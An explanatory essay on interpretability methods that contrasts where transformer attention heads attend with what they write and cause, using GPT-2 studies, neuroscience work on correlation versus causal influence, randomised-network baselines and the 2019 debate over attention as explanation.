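# Separating what a network component attends to from what it causes downstream

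## What an attention head reads and what it writes

An attention head is a small, repeated part of the transformer, the neural network design behind almost all current language models. At each position in a text, a head takes a weighted mix of information from the available positions and adds the result to the model's running computation. The weights form the head's attention pattern, which anyone with access to the model's internals can plot as a grid or as lines between words. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's behaviour from what happens inside it, have used such plots for years.

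An attention plot shows where a head reads from, but not what it writes. A head that puts most of its weight on a person's name may copy the name, suppress it, record its position or add almost nothing, and telling these apart requires numbers that the plot doesn't include. An auditor, meaning anyone who uses a model's internals to check claims about it, would therefore be mistaken to report from the plot alone that the head "retrieves the name".

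Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found most of these cases in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads. They studied how it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". At the last word, a few heads attend to "Mary" and copy it into the prediction. Two more attend to the names in the same way but lower the score of whichever name they attend to. Other heads attend from the last word to the second "John", and their output makes the copying heads attend less to "John". Another two attend from the second "John" back to the first and pass on its position. All of these heads attend to names, but only the ones that copy "Mary" can be described as retrieving the name.

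### From text to prediction

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 50,000 entries or more. A position in an attention plot may therefore represent only part of a word. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is one token when it follows a space but otherwise splits into two, "R" and "alph".

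The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and thousands or more in a large one. It then keeps one running vector at each position, called the residual stream. The rest of the transformer is a stack of layers, each normally containing a set of attention heads followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of artificial neurons. Every component computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back in. A head "reads" by multiplying the stream by a weight matrix and "writes" by adding a vector to it. Nothing erases earlier contents, although a later component can cancel them by adding their negative.

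MLPs process information within a single position, and attention heads move it between positions (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, 2025). In the sentence above, "Mary" can affect the prediction at the final "to" only because a head, or a chain of heads, carried information there.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by an unembedding matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, its logit. A function named softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total, turns the logits into probabilities. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out a useful consequence. The final residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, so each logit is a sum too, with one term for every head,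 one for every MLP and one for the original token. The head's own term is what direct logit attribution measures. (Most models rescale the stream just before the unembedding, so the terms add up exactly only if one holds that scale fixed.)

### The head's two equations

The vector $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ as the head receives it. The head has four weight matrices. Three of them, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, map $x_j$ to a query, a key and a value, which are shorter vectors of length $d$, often 64 or 128. The fourth, $W_O$, maps a vector of length $d$ back to the full width of the residual stream.

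The first equation produces the attention pattern:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The rows of $Q$ and $K$ are the queries and keys of all positions. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ is a matching score, and the softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing with the dimension $d$ of the vectors. In a model that generates text from left to right, a mask sets the weight on later positions to zero.

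The second equation gives what the head adds to the residual stream at position $i$:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

An attention head scales the vector $W_O W_V x_j$ from each earlier position by the attention weight $A_{ij}$ and adds up the scaled vectors. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, instead describes stacking the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplying the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that multiplying each head's result by its own slice of that matrix and adding the products gives the same output, which is why it makes sense to speak of what one head writes.

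### Separate weights for where and what

Elhage and colleagues call the query and key weights the QK circuit and the value and output weights the OV circuit. The QK circuit determines $A$ through the matching score between two positions, $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j / \sqrt{d}$. Given $A$, the OV circuit determines what the head carries, with each position $j$ supplying the vector $W_O W_V x_j$. The two circuits have no weights in common. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, still describes heads in these terms.

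A head's attention pattern $A$ does not determine what the head writes. If we flip the sign of every number in a working head's $W_O$, its attention pattern on the same input stays the same, but everything it writes is reversed. If we instead set $W_O$ to zero, the pattern is again unchanged, but the head writes nothing. Studying $A$ alone therefore cannot distinguish the three versions. In GPT-2 small, the heads that copy names and the heads that suppress them are close to a natural example of the original and sign-flipped versions.

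Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns fixed. In the simplified models they analysed, which have attention heads but no MLPs or rescaling steps, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the tokens, because computing the attention patterns is the only nonlinear step.

The split explains a class of errors. In a one-layer model, a single head may help predict both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV circuit makes an attended "keep" raise the scores of "mind" and "bay". But the OV circuit's output doesn't depend on which of the two words is attending to "keep". The head must therefore also raise the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", and Elhage and colleagues often saw such unwanted pairings in the weights.

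The weights that determine what a head attends to are separate from those that determine what it writes, but they are related because training adjusts them together. In one of the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied whatever they attended to. Assuming that a head copies what it attends to would have worked well for that model, but it fails as a general rule, including in GPT-2 small.

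Both circuits also take their input from the same residual stream. By the middle layers, $x_j$ holds information that earlier heads have moved there, in addition to information about the word at position $j$. For example, the GPT-2 small heads that attend to the second "John" carry information about where the *first* "John" stood, although they hardly attend to that position, because earlier heads had moved the information to the second "John". An attention pattern therefore shows that a head draws on a position, but not that it reads the word there.

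Convenience is probably much of the reason people infer a head's output from its attention pattern. The pattern is a small grid of numbers between zero and one, while a value is a dense vector whose individual coordinates need not correspond to anything a person could name. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026), which proposes a transformer with a more readable value side, calls the OV circuit "the opaque half" of attention.

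### How far the textbook head matches current models

The equations above describe classic multi-head attention, which few recent models use unchanged. In *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, Raschka counts the mechanisms used across 138 entries in a gallery of language model designs. Classic multi-head attention appears in 4 entries, grouped-query attention or a close relative in 96, and some kind of latent attention in 36. These categories can overlap.

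Raschka explains in *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs* that grouped-query attention saves memory by having several heads share one set of keys and values. Each head keeps its own queries and its own slice of the output matrix, so two heads with shared values can still attend to different positions and write different outputs. Latent attention stores a compressed vector from which the model reconstructs keys and values. Some designs add an output gate, which scales the head's result before it enters the residual stream. If the gate is close to zero, a head can have a sharp attention pattern but write almost nothing.

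*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model family, departs furthest from the standard attention design. One vector serves as both key and value, so the weights that determine where a head attends are no longer fully separate from those that determine what it copies. Only the query and output weights remain distinct. Most of the items a head attends to are compressed blocks of several tokens, and the rest are single tokens from a short recent window. An extra learned term in the softmax denominator lets the attention weights sum to less than one, even to nearly zero. The residual stream is split into several parallel streams, which the model remixes between layers. An auditor therefore has to work out again what each head reads and writes. But each attended item still contributes a vector multiplied by an attention weight, and a plot of the attention weights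 still doesn't show that vector.

Some layers have no attention pattern to plot. Raschka's count includes 23 designs that replace many of their attention layers with recurrent or linear-attention layers, which update a running memory without forming the usual grid of token-to-token weights.

### An invented example

Suppose a head at the last position of a sentence attends to three tokens: a name, a verb and a comma. Let $u$ be the unembedding vector of the correct answer and $x_j$ the head's input at token $j$. Then $u \cdot W_O W_V x_j$ is the amount token $j$ would add to the correct answer's logit if it received all of the head's attention.

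| Token | Attention weight | Effect on the logit at full attention | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.80 | +0.1 | +0.08 |
| Verb | 0.15 | +4 | +0.60 |
| Comma | 0.05 | −6 | −0.30 |
| Total | 1.00 | | +0.38 |

The name receives four fifths of the attention but has the smallest effect on the correct logit. Without the name's term in the sum, the head still adds 0.30 to that logit. Without the verb's term, the head's contribution falls to −0.22. The comma receives a twentieth of the attention, yet its term lowers the correct logit, and its effect is almost four times as large as the name's. "This head retrieves the name" would therefore describe the attention weights in the second column fairly, but not the head's effect on the output.

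The attention weights still help determine what the head writes. Shifting 0.10 of the weight from the name to the verb, with everything else unchanged, raises the total from +0.38 to +0.77. *Attention Is All You Need* describes the softmax output as "the weights on the values", and they are literally coefficients in the sum that the model computes. A correlation is different because an observer calculates it afterwards from two sets of measurements, and it plays no part in producing either set.

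Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, class the reading of attention plots among methods that "observe correlations". That description is fair for the step from a pattern to a claim about behaviour, but misleading for the weight itself, because a weight of 0.80 is a fact about the computation. They are surely right that the trouble started with early work, which assumed, usually without saying so, that tokens with high attention must matter to the decision. The error is to treat the weight as if it were all of what the head writes, when it is only one factor in a product.

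Attention weights must sum to one, which makes the error easier to make. A head with nothing useful to carry still has to put its weight somewhere. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) found that the location of attention alone did not distinguish idle heads from working ones.

### Three questions to keep apart

Anyone who wants to say what a head does faces three questions, and an answer to one is not an answer to the next.

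1. Where does the head attend?
2. What does it write?
3. What changes if someone removes it?

The attention pattern answers the first question and provides input-side evidence, which is evidence about what a component attends to or what activates it. The other two questions require output-side evidence, which covers what the component writes and what changes downstream because of it. Saying that a head "retrieves the name" makes claims about both what the head attends to and what it writes, and most readers will take it to imply something about the downstream effect too.

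The third needs its own test because later heads and MLPs also read what a head wrote, so its direct contribution to a logit is only part of its influence. In the invented example, removing the head directly lowers the correct logit by 0.38, but the full change could be larger, smaller or of the opposite sign once later layers have processed the altered residual stream. Measuring the full change requires intervening on the running model, by ablation (removing the head's contribution) or by patching in the head's activation from another run.

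Wang and colleagues measured what the copying heads in GPT-2 small attend to, what they write, and what happens when they are removed. The heads attend to "Mary", and to the corresponding name in similar sentences, with an average weight of 0.59. To see what the heads write, the researchers passed the residual stream at a name's position through each head's OV circuit and on to the logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head, so the guess from the attention pattern was right in this case. But when the researchers removed all of these heads at once, the difference between the logits of the correct and wrong names fell by only 5%, because other heads, which the team had not previously identified, took over the copying.

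## What brain imaging learned about correlation and causal influence

Brain scans show which regions become active together, but neuroscientists usually want to know which regions influence which others. They have disputed for decades how far recordings can answer that question, and the dispute began long before researchers plotted attention patterns in neural networks.

Much of the trouble came from the word "connected", which can mean that nerve fibres join two regions, that their activity rises and falls together, or that changing one would change the other. A researcher who doesn't decide which meaning to claim can easily collect evidence for one and report another.

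### Structural, functional and effective connectivity

Structural connectivity refers to the anatomical connections between brain regions. *From Structure to Circuits* (Pang and Snead, 2016) describes how researchers map them with diffusion imaging, a form of MRI that traces bundles of nerve fibres from the movement of water.

The other two terms are in current use largely because of Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, who described them in reviews of 1994 and 2011. Functional connectivity is statistical dependence between the activity of two brain regions. Effective connectivity is the causal influence of one region on another. *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling* (Friston, Moran and Seth, 2013) explains that a researcher who reports functional connectivity has rejected the hypothesis that two signals are independent, but has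 taken no position on how the dependence arose. Effective connectivity always has a direction, and researchers estimate it by fitting an explicit causal model. In early use, the term meant the simplest circuit diagram that would explain the recorded responses.

A circuit diagram that explains brain recordings may still be wrong about what would happen if someone interfered with the brain. Mehler and Kording (2018), in *The lure of misleading causal statements in functional connectivity research*, therefore say that region A influences region B if perturbing A, for example with a magnetic pulse, would change B's activity. An auditor who asks what an attention head does downstream is asking about influence in the same sense.

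### An invented common driver

Suppose region X drives regions Y and Z, and there is no connection between Y and Z:

$$Y = 0.8X + e_Y, \qquad Z = 0.8X + e_Z$$

All three regions have mean zero and variance one, so the independent noise terms $e_Y$ and $e_Z$ each have variance $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. The correlation between Y and Z is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, which would look like a strong connection. Suppose an experimenter silences Y by holding it at zero. Y doesn't appear in the equation for Z, so Z is unchanged, with mean zero and variance one.

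An analyst who has only recordings might try to imitate the experiment by selecting the moments when Y happened to be zero. X was probably close to zero at those moments too, so the variance of Z falls to $1 - 0.64^2 = 0.59$, even though Y has no effect on Z.

If the analyst also records X and subtracts what it predicts from Y and Z, the remaining correlation between them (the partial correlation) is zero. But this requires an accurate recording of X. If the recording correlates at only 0.8 with the true activity of X, the partial correlation is still 0.39, and the analyst would probably report a link.

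The correlation between two variables can also change when the connection between them has not. If the influence of X on Y weakens from 0.8 to 0.4 and Y keeps its variance of one, the correlation between Y and Z drops from 0.64 to 0.32. Novelli, Friston and Razi (2024), in *Spectral dynamic causal modeling*, derive the general result for a standard brain model. Changing a single causal influence can alter every pairwise correlation, and the correlations that change most may not be between the pairs whose causal connection changed most.

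A correlation can even have the opposite sign from the causal effect. Mehler and Kording imagine a brain that switches between two states of attention. Neuron A is active and neuron B is quiet in one state, and the reverse holds in the other. Within each state, A excites B. Someone who pools the recordings without knowing about the states will find a negative correlation and may conclude that A suppresses B.

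### How Granger causality uses time

Causes come before their effects, so one way to add direction to a correlation is to use the order of events. Granger causality, which neuroscientists borrowed from econometrics, does this through prediction. In the invented network, an analyst would first predict Z from its own past and note the variance of the errors. The analyst would then add the past of Y to the prediction, refit, and compare the two error variances:

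$$F_{Y \to Z} = \ln \frac{\text{error variance without the past of } Y}{\text{error variance with the past of } Y}$$

If Y's past doesn't help, the ratio is one and $F$ is zero. If it does help, Y "Granger-causes" Z. The analyst repeats the calculation from Z to Y and compares the two results to see which direction is stronger.

The common driver can make this method give a false result too. Suppose X influences Y after one time step and Z after two, and X is unpredictable from one step to the next. Z's past then doesn't help predict Z, so the first error variance is 1. Adding the latest value of Y as a predictor reduces the error variance to 0.59, which gives $F = 0.53$. Y appears to cause Z, but silencing Y still has no effect on Z. If the analyst also included the past of X, the error variance would be 0.36 with or without Y, and $F$ would be zero.

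A causal reading of $F$ therefore assumes that the analyst has recorded any common driver and that the recorded signals preserve the order of the neural events. The usual version of the method also requires signals whose statistics stay stable over time. Friston and colleagues add that the method treats random fluctuations as independent from one moment to the next, which is doubtful in a brain, where the fluctuations come from other neurons operating at similar speeds. They classify Granger causality as directed *functional* connectivity, which means that, despite its name, it measures a statistical dependence that has a direction.

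For functional MRI (fMRI), the assumption about timing is the most fragile. The scanner measures changes in blood, which follow neural activity by seconds, and the delay varies between regions. A region with a fast blood response can seem to lead one that was active first.

### How dynamic causal modelling uses a model of the brain

Dynamic causal modelling (DCM), which Friston and colleagues introduced for fMRI in 2003, starts instead with a model of how hidden neural activity might produce the recordings. The researcher then looks for the version of the model that best explains the recordings. Novelli and colleagues set out the steps for spectral DCM, the variant researchers now use most for scans of people at rest.

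The first ingredient is an equation for neural activity:

$$\dot{x} = Ax + v$$

Here $x$ lists the activity of each region, $\dot{x}$ is how fast that activity changes, and $v$ stands for spontaneous fluctuations. The matrix $A$ holds the effective connectivity. Its entry $a_{12}$ is the rate, measured in hertz (change per second), at which activity in region 2 changes activity in region 1 with everything else held fixed. The diagonal entries are negative, so activity in a region dies away when nothing sustains it.

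The second is an observation function, which converts hidden activity into a scanner signal, with separate blood-response parameters for each region. Novelli and colleagues compare it to calculating how late and how loud thunder will be from the distance of the lightning. DCM can therefore account for a slow blood response in one region, which plain Granger causality would treat as late neural activity.

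The researcher then fits the model, adjusting $A$ and the other parameters until the predicted correlations match the recorded ones at all time lags. Usually the researcher compares several candidate networks with different arrows. Each gets a score called the model evidence, which rewards fit and penalises complexity, and the researcher takes the influences from the network with the highest score.

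*The Hierarchical Organization of the Default, Dorsal Attention and Salience Networks* (Zhou, Friston and colleagues, 2017) used dynamic causal modelling (DCM) to study how these brain networks influence each other in 404 adolescents and young adults. The default network is active during rest, and its activity tends to fall when activity in the other two, which are involved in outward attention, rises. A correlation is the same in both directions, so it can't show which side is responsible, and earlier studies using Granger causality had disagreed about this. In the DCM analysis, the attention networks inhibited the default network, while most of the connections in the other direction were excitatory. According to the model, the negative correlation therefore reflected influences of opposite sign. However, Zhou and colleagues inferred these influences from recordings alone, without perturbing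 brain activity to test them.

DCM works only if its equations are roughly right and its list of regions includes the ones that matter. Spectral DCM also assumes that the fluctuations in each region are independent of those in the others. In the invented network, leaving X out of the model would break this assumption, because X feeds the same fluctuations to both Y and Z. The fitted model would then tend to include a connection that doesn't exist to account for their correlation. A researcher can add an unrecorded region to the model, but first has to suspect that the region is there. Friston and colleagues describe a study of anaesthesia in which a model with a hidden source in the thalamus, deep in the brain, did better than models of the recorded cortex alone.

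### Two tests with a known answer

*Identifying Neural Drivers with Functional MRI* (David, Guillemain and colleagues, 2008) tested both methods on rats bred to have absence seizures, which last about 20 seconds and recur roughly every minute when the animal rests. Earlier recordings had traced the seizures to the patch of somatosensory cortex that handles touch around the mouth. The team scanned six rats, implanted electrodes in five others, and examined whether each method identified that patch, the thalamus or the striatum as the driver.

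Granger causality applied directly to the scans suggested that the striatum was driving the cortex. The $F$ value from striatum to cortex exceeded the value in the other direction by 0.047 (p < 0.001). The cortical patch was active first, but it looked late because its blood response was abnormally slow, about 21 seconds wide at half its height, compared with 8.5 seconds in the striatum and 7 in the thalamus.

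After the team used a model of the blood response to estimate the underlying neural activity, Granger causality identified the cortex as the driver, by a margin of 0.017 over the striatum (p = 0.038) and 0.032 over the thalamus (p = 0.002). DCM also identified the cortex as the driver for the group, although in one rat the best single model had the striatum as the driver. The electrode recordings were consistent with these results, with the spike in the cortex peaking on average 5.5 milliseconds before the one in the thalamus and 10 milliseconds before the one in the striatum.

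This is good evidence that recordings can sometimes recover the right direction, and that a reasonable-looking analysis can get it backwards with high statistical confidence. But the conditions were favourable, because David and colleagues chose three regions they already had reason to think important. Even the corrected Granger analysis found a weak influence from striatum to thalamus (p = 0.046) that the electrode recordings did not support. The reference answer also came mostly from recordings. The most direct intervention on the cortical patch was in unpublished work cited in the paper, in which applying a nerve toxin there suppressed the seizures.

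The word "driver" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the region where a seizure begins or any region that can change it. David and colleagues note that drugs acting on the striatum can suppress or worsen the rats' seizures, so the striatum influences the seizures even if they start elsewhere.

A team led by Stephen Smith at FMRIB, Oxford's functional MRI centre, instead used simulated scans, for which the true connections were known. *NetSim*, published in 2011, contains 28 simulations with different networks, scanning protocols and sources of error, typically with 50 simulated subjects each. Several methods, including partial correlation, were good at detecting whether two regions were connected. The direction of a connection was harder to recover, and methods based on time lags, such as Granger causality, performed very poorly.

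Before any of this analysis, researchers have to decide which patches of brain count as one region. The most striking result was that the estimated networks were much less accurate when FMRIB drew the boundaries in the wrong places.

Neither test settled whether Granger causality works on fMRI data. Friston and colleagues cite later theoretical work suggesting that varying blood responses may not make the method fail on their own, but do when combined with slow sampling and measurement noise, both of which are normal in fMRI. In *Dynamic causal modeling and Granger causality* (2011), Friston, the main developer of the rival method, apologised for his earlier "superficial and dismissive" treatment of Granger causality and denied that he had meant to rule it out for fMRI.

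### The dispute over dynamic causal modelling

In 2012 Gabriele Lohmann and colleagues criticized DCM, arguing that the number of possible models grows extremely quickly, that the procedure for choosing among them may not be valid, and that nobody had properly validated the models.

The first objection is easy to check. Among $n$ regions there are $n(n-1)$ possible arrows, each present or absent. Three regions allow 64 networks, five allow about a million, and the 15 regions in Zhou and colleagues' study allow more than $10^{63}$. Someone who compares a dozen networks has ruled out almost none of the possibilities. The second and third objections are related to this, because the model evidence ranks candidates only against each other, and one will rank first even if all of them are poor.

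Friston's group and Michael Breakspear both published replies. Lohmann, Erfurth and colleagues (2013) answered in *Response to commentaries on our paper* that a debate about the method's validity was "long overdue". In their 2013 review, Friston and colleagues presented DCM as a tool for testing specific hypotheses, which makes it less of a problem to compare only a few candidate models. They also cited animal studies that had checked DCM's estimates against drug manipulations and chemical measurements in the brain, but they accepted that how to specify and search the space of models was an "outstanding conceptual issue".

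Later software made it feasible to search through many candidate networks. Zhou and colleagues fitted one network with every connection present, then used a fast approximation to score versions with connections removed, and pruned until the score stopped improving. This method can't add a region that the full network left out.

The best-scoring model may also not be the one that generated the data. *There’s no such thing as a ‘true’ model* describes simulations of human electrical recordings in which the best-scoring model was more complex than the true one. The form of the complexity penalty caused this error, so a researcher could follow the procedure correctly and still report changes in connections that had not changed.

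The replies above don't fully answer Mehler and Kording's more fundamental objection. DCM selects one model from a class, and enlarging the class can change the conclusion. The arrows in the selected model are causal in a mathematical sense, but whether they are causal in the brain depends on regions and neurons that nobody recorded.

### Choosing words that match the measurement

Mehler and Kording think the vocabulary itself misled the field. "Connectivity", "flow" and "causality" have ordinary meanings that the statistics don't establish. They suggest plainer terms such as "correlations", "improvement in predictive power" and "model comparison". They also criticize a 2008 paper that Kording co-wrote, which credited such methods with revealing a great deal about interactions between brain structures. It could have reported just that the activity of some neurons was a good predictor of the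 activity of others.

Applied to the invented network, the advice gives four different claims about Y and Z.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Result in the invented network |
|---|---|---|
| Y and Z are correlated | Recordings of both | Yes, at 0.64 |
| The past of Y helps predict Z | Recordings over time | Yes if X goes unrecorded, no if X is included |
| A model with an arrow from Y to Z explains the recordings best | Comparison of rival models | Depends on whether a rival includes X |
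| Changing Y changes Z | An intervention on Y | No |

Someone who writes down the row before starting knows which experiment to run, and knows what a positive result won't support.

Researchers still disagree about how pessimistic to be about recordings. Mehler and Kording argue that far more activity goes unobserved than observed. In a simple linear brain with $N$ neurons and $K$ recorded signals, the recordings leave $N^2 - K^2$ dimensions of possible wiring undetermined. With 1,000 neurons and two signals, that is 999,996 out of a million. They also cite a simulation in which hiding a fifth of the neurons cut the accuracy of the reconstructed network from 100% to 70%, where guessing would give 50%.

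Reid and colleagues (2019) were more hopeful. Mehler and Kording describe them as holding that correcting for known confounders improves causal inference even if others remain hidden. Mehler and Kording reply that such corrections improve prediction, but that the causal benefit is speculative. The invented network partly supports both views, because controlling for a noisy recording of X moved the estimate from 0.64 toward the true influence of zero, but only as far as 0.39.

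### Three more lessons from neuroscience

Recording everything would remove the hidden drivers, but researchers could still misdescribe what a part does. One reason is that they tend to characterise a neuron by its receptive field, meaning what excites it. Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski argued in 1988 that this is not enough to establish what the neuron does. They trained a small artificial network to estimate a surface's curvature from its shading, and found intermediate units that responded to bars and edges, much like the cells in visual cortex that people call edge detectors. To see what a unit contributed to estimating curvature, they had to look at its "projective field", meaning the units it feeds and how it affects them. An attention head's pattern is closer to a receptive field, and its output weights are the start of its projective field.

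In 2006, Russell Poldrack drew attention to a second mistake, reverse inference, in which a researcher sees a region become active and concludes that the person is using the mental process the region is known for. But most regions take part in many processes. In an invented example, a region is active in 80% of tasks that involve fear and 40% of tasks that don't, and one task in ten involves fear. Of 100 tasks, the region is active in 8 with fear and 36 without, so its activity raises the probability of fear from 10% to only 18%. An auditor makes the same inference by treating a head's attention to a name in a new prompt as a sign of retrieval because the head previously attended to names while retrieving them. The inference is less reliable the more often the head attends to names for other reasons.

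The third lesson is that an intervention can correctly show what breaks when a part is missing without showing what the part is for. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording treated a simulated microprocessor as if it were a brain. The chip was the MOS 6502, which powered early home computers and game consoles, and its "behaviours" were three video games. They removed transistors one at a time and found some whose loss stopped only one game, such as *Donkey Kong*, from starting. Each transistor does a small generic job, such as forming part of a circuit that adds numbers, and one game happened to depend on that job where another didn't. The usual logic of brain lesions would name these transistors after the game that failed, but the results don't justify that.

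### What carries over to transformers

An auditor of a language model is in a much better position than someone with a brain scanner. The auditor has the complete wiring in the weights and can record every activation, set any of them to any value, and run the same text again to compare. The auditor can therefore avoid Mehler and Kording's central worry, that two recorded signals may be correlated because something unrecorded drives both.

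Common drivers can still produce correlations between attention heads. Two heads can have closely related attention patterns because both respond to the same words. Heads in the same layer of a standard transformer read the same residual stream in parallel, so within one pass over a text neither can affect the other, however strong the correlation. Across layers, almost any head can read what any earlier head wrote, so the auditor has to intervene to find out whether one affects the other.

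Full access to a network's internals is not enough to establish causal influence when components are redundant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of how researchers draw conclusions from those internals, includes a small example. An input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1, so the output always equals X.

Suppose two interchangeable nodes, A and B, can each produce a network's output alone. A researcher tests an explanation by switching off every node outside it and checking whether the output survives. "A produces the output" and "B produces the output" both pass, because the output still follows either node when the other is set to zero. "Both produce the output" also passes. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, since A and B are interchangeable. A researcher who removes only A will see no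 change and may conclude that A has no effect.

A different intervention separates the three explanations. When the researcher gives the network an input of 0 and forces A to 1, the output becomes 1, which would be impossible if only B fed the output. Forcing B to 1 has the same effect, so the only explanation left is that both nodes feed the output. Removing A had no effect, but that showed only that the network could work without A, not that A had no influence. Brain researchers know this problem from patients and animals in which other brain regions compensate for an injury, and the heads that took over copying in GPT-2 small are an example in a language model. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidate explanations.

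The problem of choosing a unit also applies to transformers. Their design fixes the boundaries between heads, so an auditor can't misdraw them in the way that *NetSim* warns about. But a head may still be the wrong size of unit for the claim, since several heads may share a job or one head may do more than one.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose signal tracked the emotional content of the pictures. It made thousands of comparisons without correcting for the increased chance of false positives.

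*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the same idea to neural networks. The "dead salmon" is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing and so can't contain the mechanism a researcher is looking for. If a method still returns an explanation, the method is at fault. The paper collects such results for many techniques, including some that intervene on the network, so intervening doesn't by itself rule out a false explanation.

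Its own experiments use probes, which are simple models trained to read some property off a network's activations. The proposed test compares a probe's score on the real network with scores on $B$ randomised copies:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised copies that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

With 100 randomised copies, the smallest possible p-value is just under 0.01. The first experiment probed BERT, a 2018 language model, for whether a film review was positive or negative. Every layer did much better than random guessing. The gap between BERT and the randomised copies grew in later layers, but it was not statistically significant at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from the copies.

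The other layers may still contain grammatical information. A word's identity already reveals much about its part of speech, and random layers pass some of that along. Guessing is therefore the wrong baseline for a claim that the model has *computed* something. In a third experiment, on where places lie in the world, the researchers kept the trained word vectors of a small model, Pythia-160m, and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, compared with about 38% after the randomised layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the word vectors and, by the end of the network, clearly better than the randomised layers. Training had therefore added something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

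A probe that passes this test has found information that training put in the model. Showing that the model uses this information requires an intervention, where the randomised control is also useful. After searching a model for the head with the largest effect on an answer, an auditor can repeat the whole search on randomised copies and count how often it finds an effect at least as large.

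## Reading attention patterns and knowing what they can show

An attention pattern shows where a head attends on one text. Auditors usually hope to learn more from it, such as where the head attends in general or which words the model's answer depended on. Learning where a head attends in general takes more text and some controlled experiments. In 2019, researchers disputed whether attention weights show which words mattered, and their experiments are still a good guide to how people misread attention plots.

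### The dispute over attention as explanation

By 2019, many researchers were presenting attention weights as reasons for a model's output. If a classifier labeled a film review negative and put most of its attention on "waste", a heatmap of the weights suggested that "waste" was responsible for the label. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights can be read this way, using models simpler than transformers.

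In most of their experiments a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions, turned each word $t$ into a vector $h_t$. A single attention mechanism gave each vector a weight $\alpha_t$, and a final layer with weights $\theta$ made the prediction from the weighted sum. For a yes-or-no task this amounts to

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\left(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\right), \qquad s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

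Here $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability, and $s_t$ is the score that word $t$ would produce if it received all the attention. $s_t$ corresponds to the "effect at full attention" in the invented example of the name, the verb and the comma.

Jain and Wallace first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, which measures how much a small change to the word would change the output. The other was the change in the output after deleting the word. They ranked words by each measure and compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average $\tau$ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets. Replacing the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately raised the averages to between 0.48 and 0.84.

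They then changed the attention weights in trained models and left everything else alone. Shuffling the weights among the words of a text often had little effect on the prediction. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many texts, they found weights with almost no overlap with the originals. In one negative review, they could move the attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the prediction.

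The equation shows why this is easy. An average film review in their data had 179 words, so it had 179 weights. These have only two constraints, that they sum to one and that $\sum_t \alpha_t s_t$ keeps its value, so there are usually many alternatives. If the BiLSTM has also spread the review's negative tone across most of the vectors, the scores $s_t$ are all similar and almost any weights give about the same prediction. The method had more trouble when the prediction depended on a few words. In hospital records, moving attention away from the words that indicated diabetes did change the prediction.

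In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) mainly tested models that classify documents by attending over sentences. They removed one sentence from the attention-weighted sum by setting its weight to zero, rescaled the other weights to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Removing the sentence with the most attention usually had a larger effect than removing a random one, but in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class.

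They also removed items one at a time, in order of either attention or gradient, until the model's predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention step, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without that mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Jain and Wallace had found a similar contrast, so the mixing is probably a large part of the problem. After mixing, the vector at "waste" can also hold information about the rest of the review, so a weight on that vector isn't a weight on the word alone.

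Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the experiments with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had picked new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation does not make the first one wrong.

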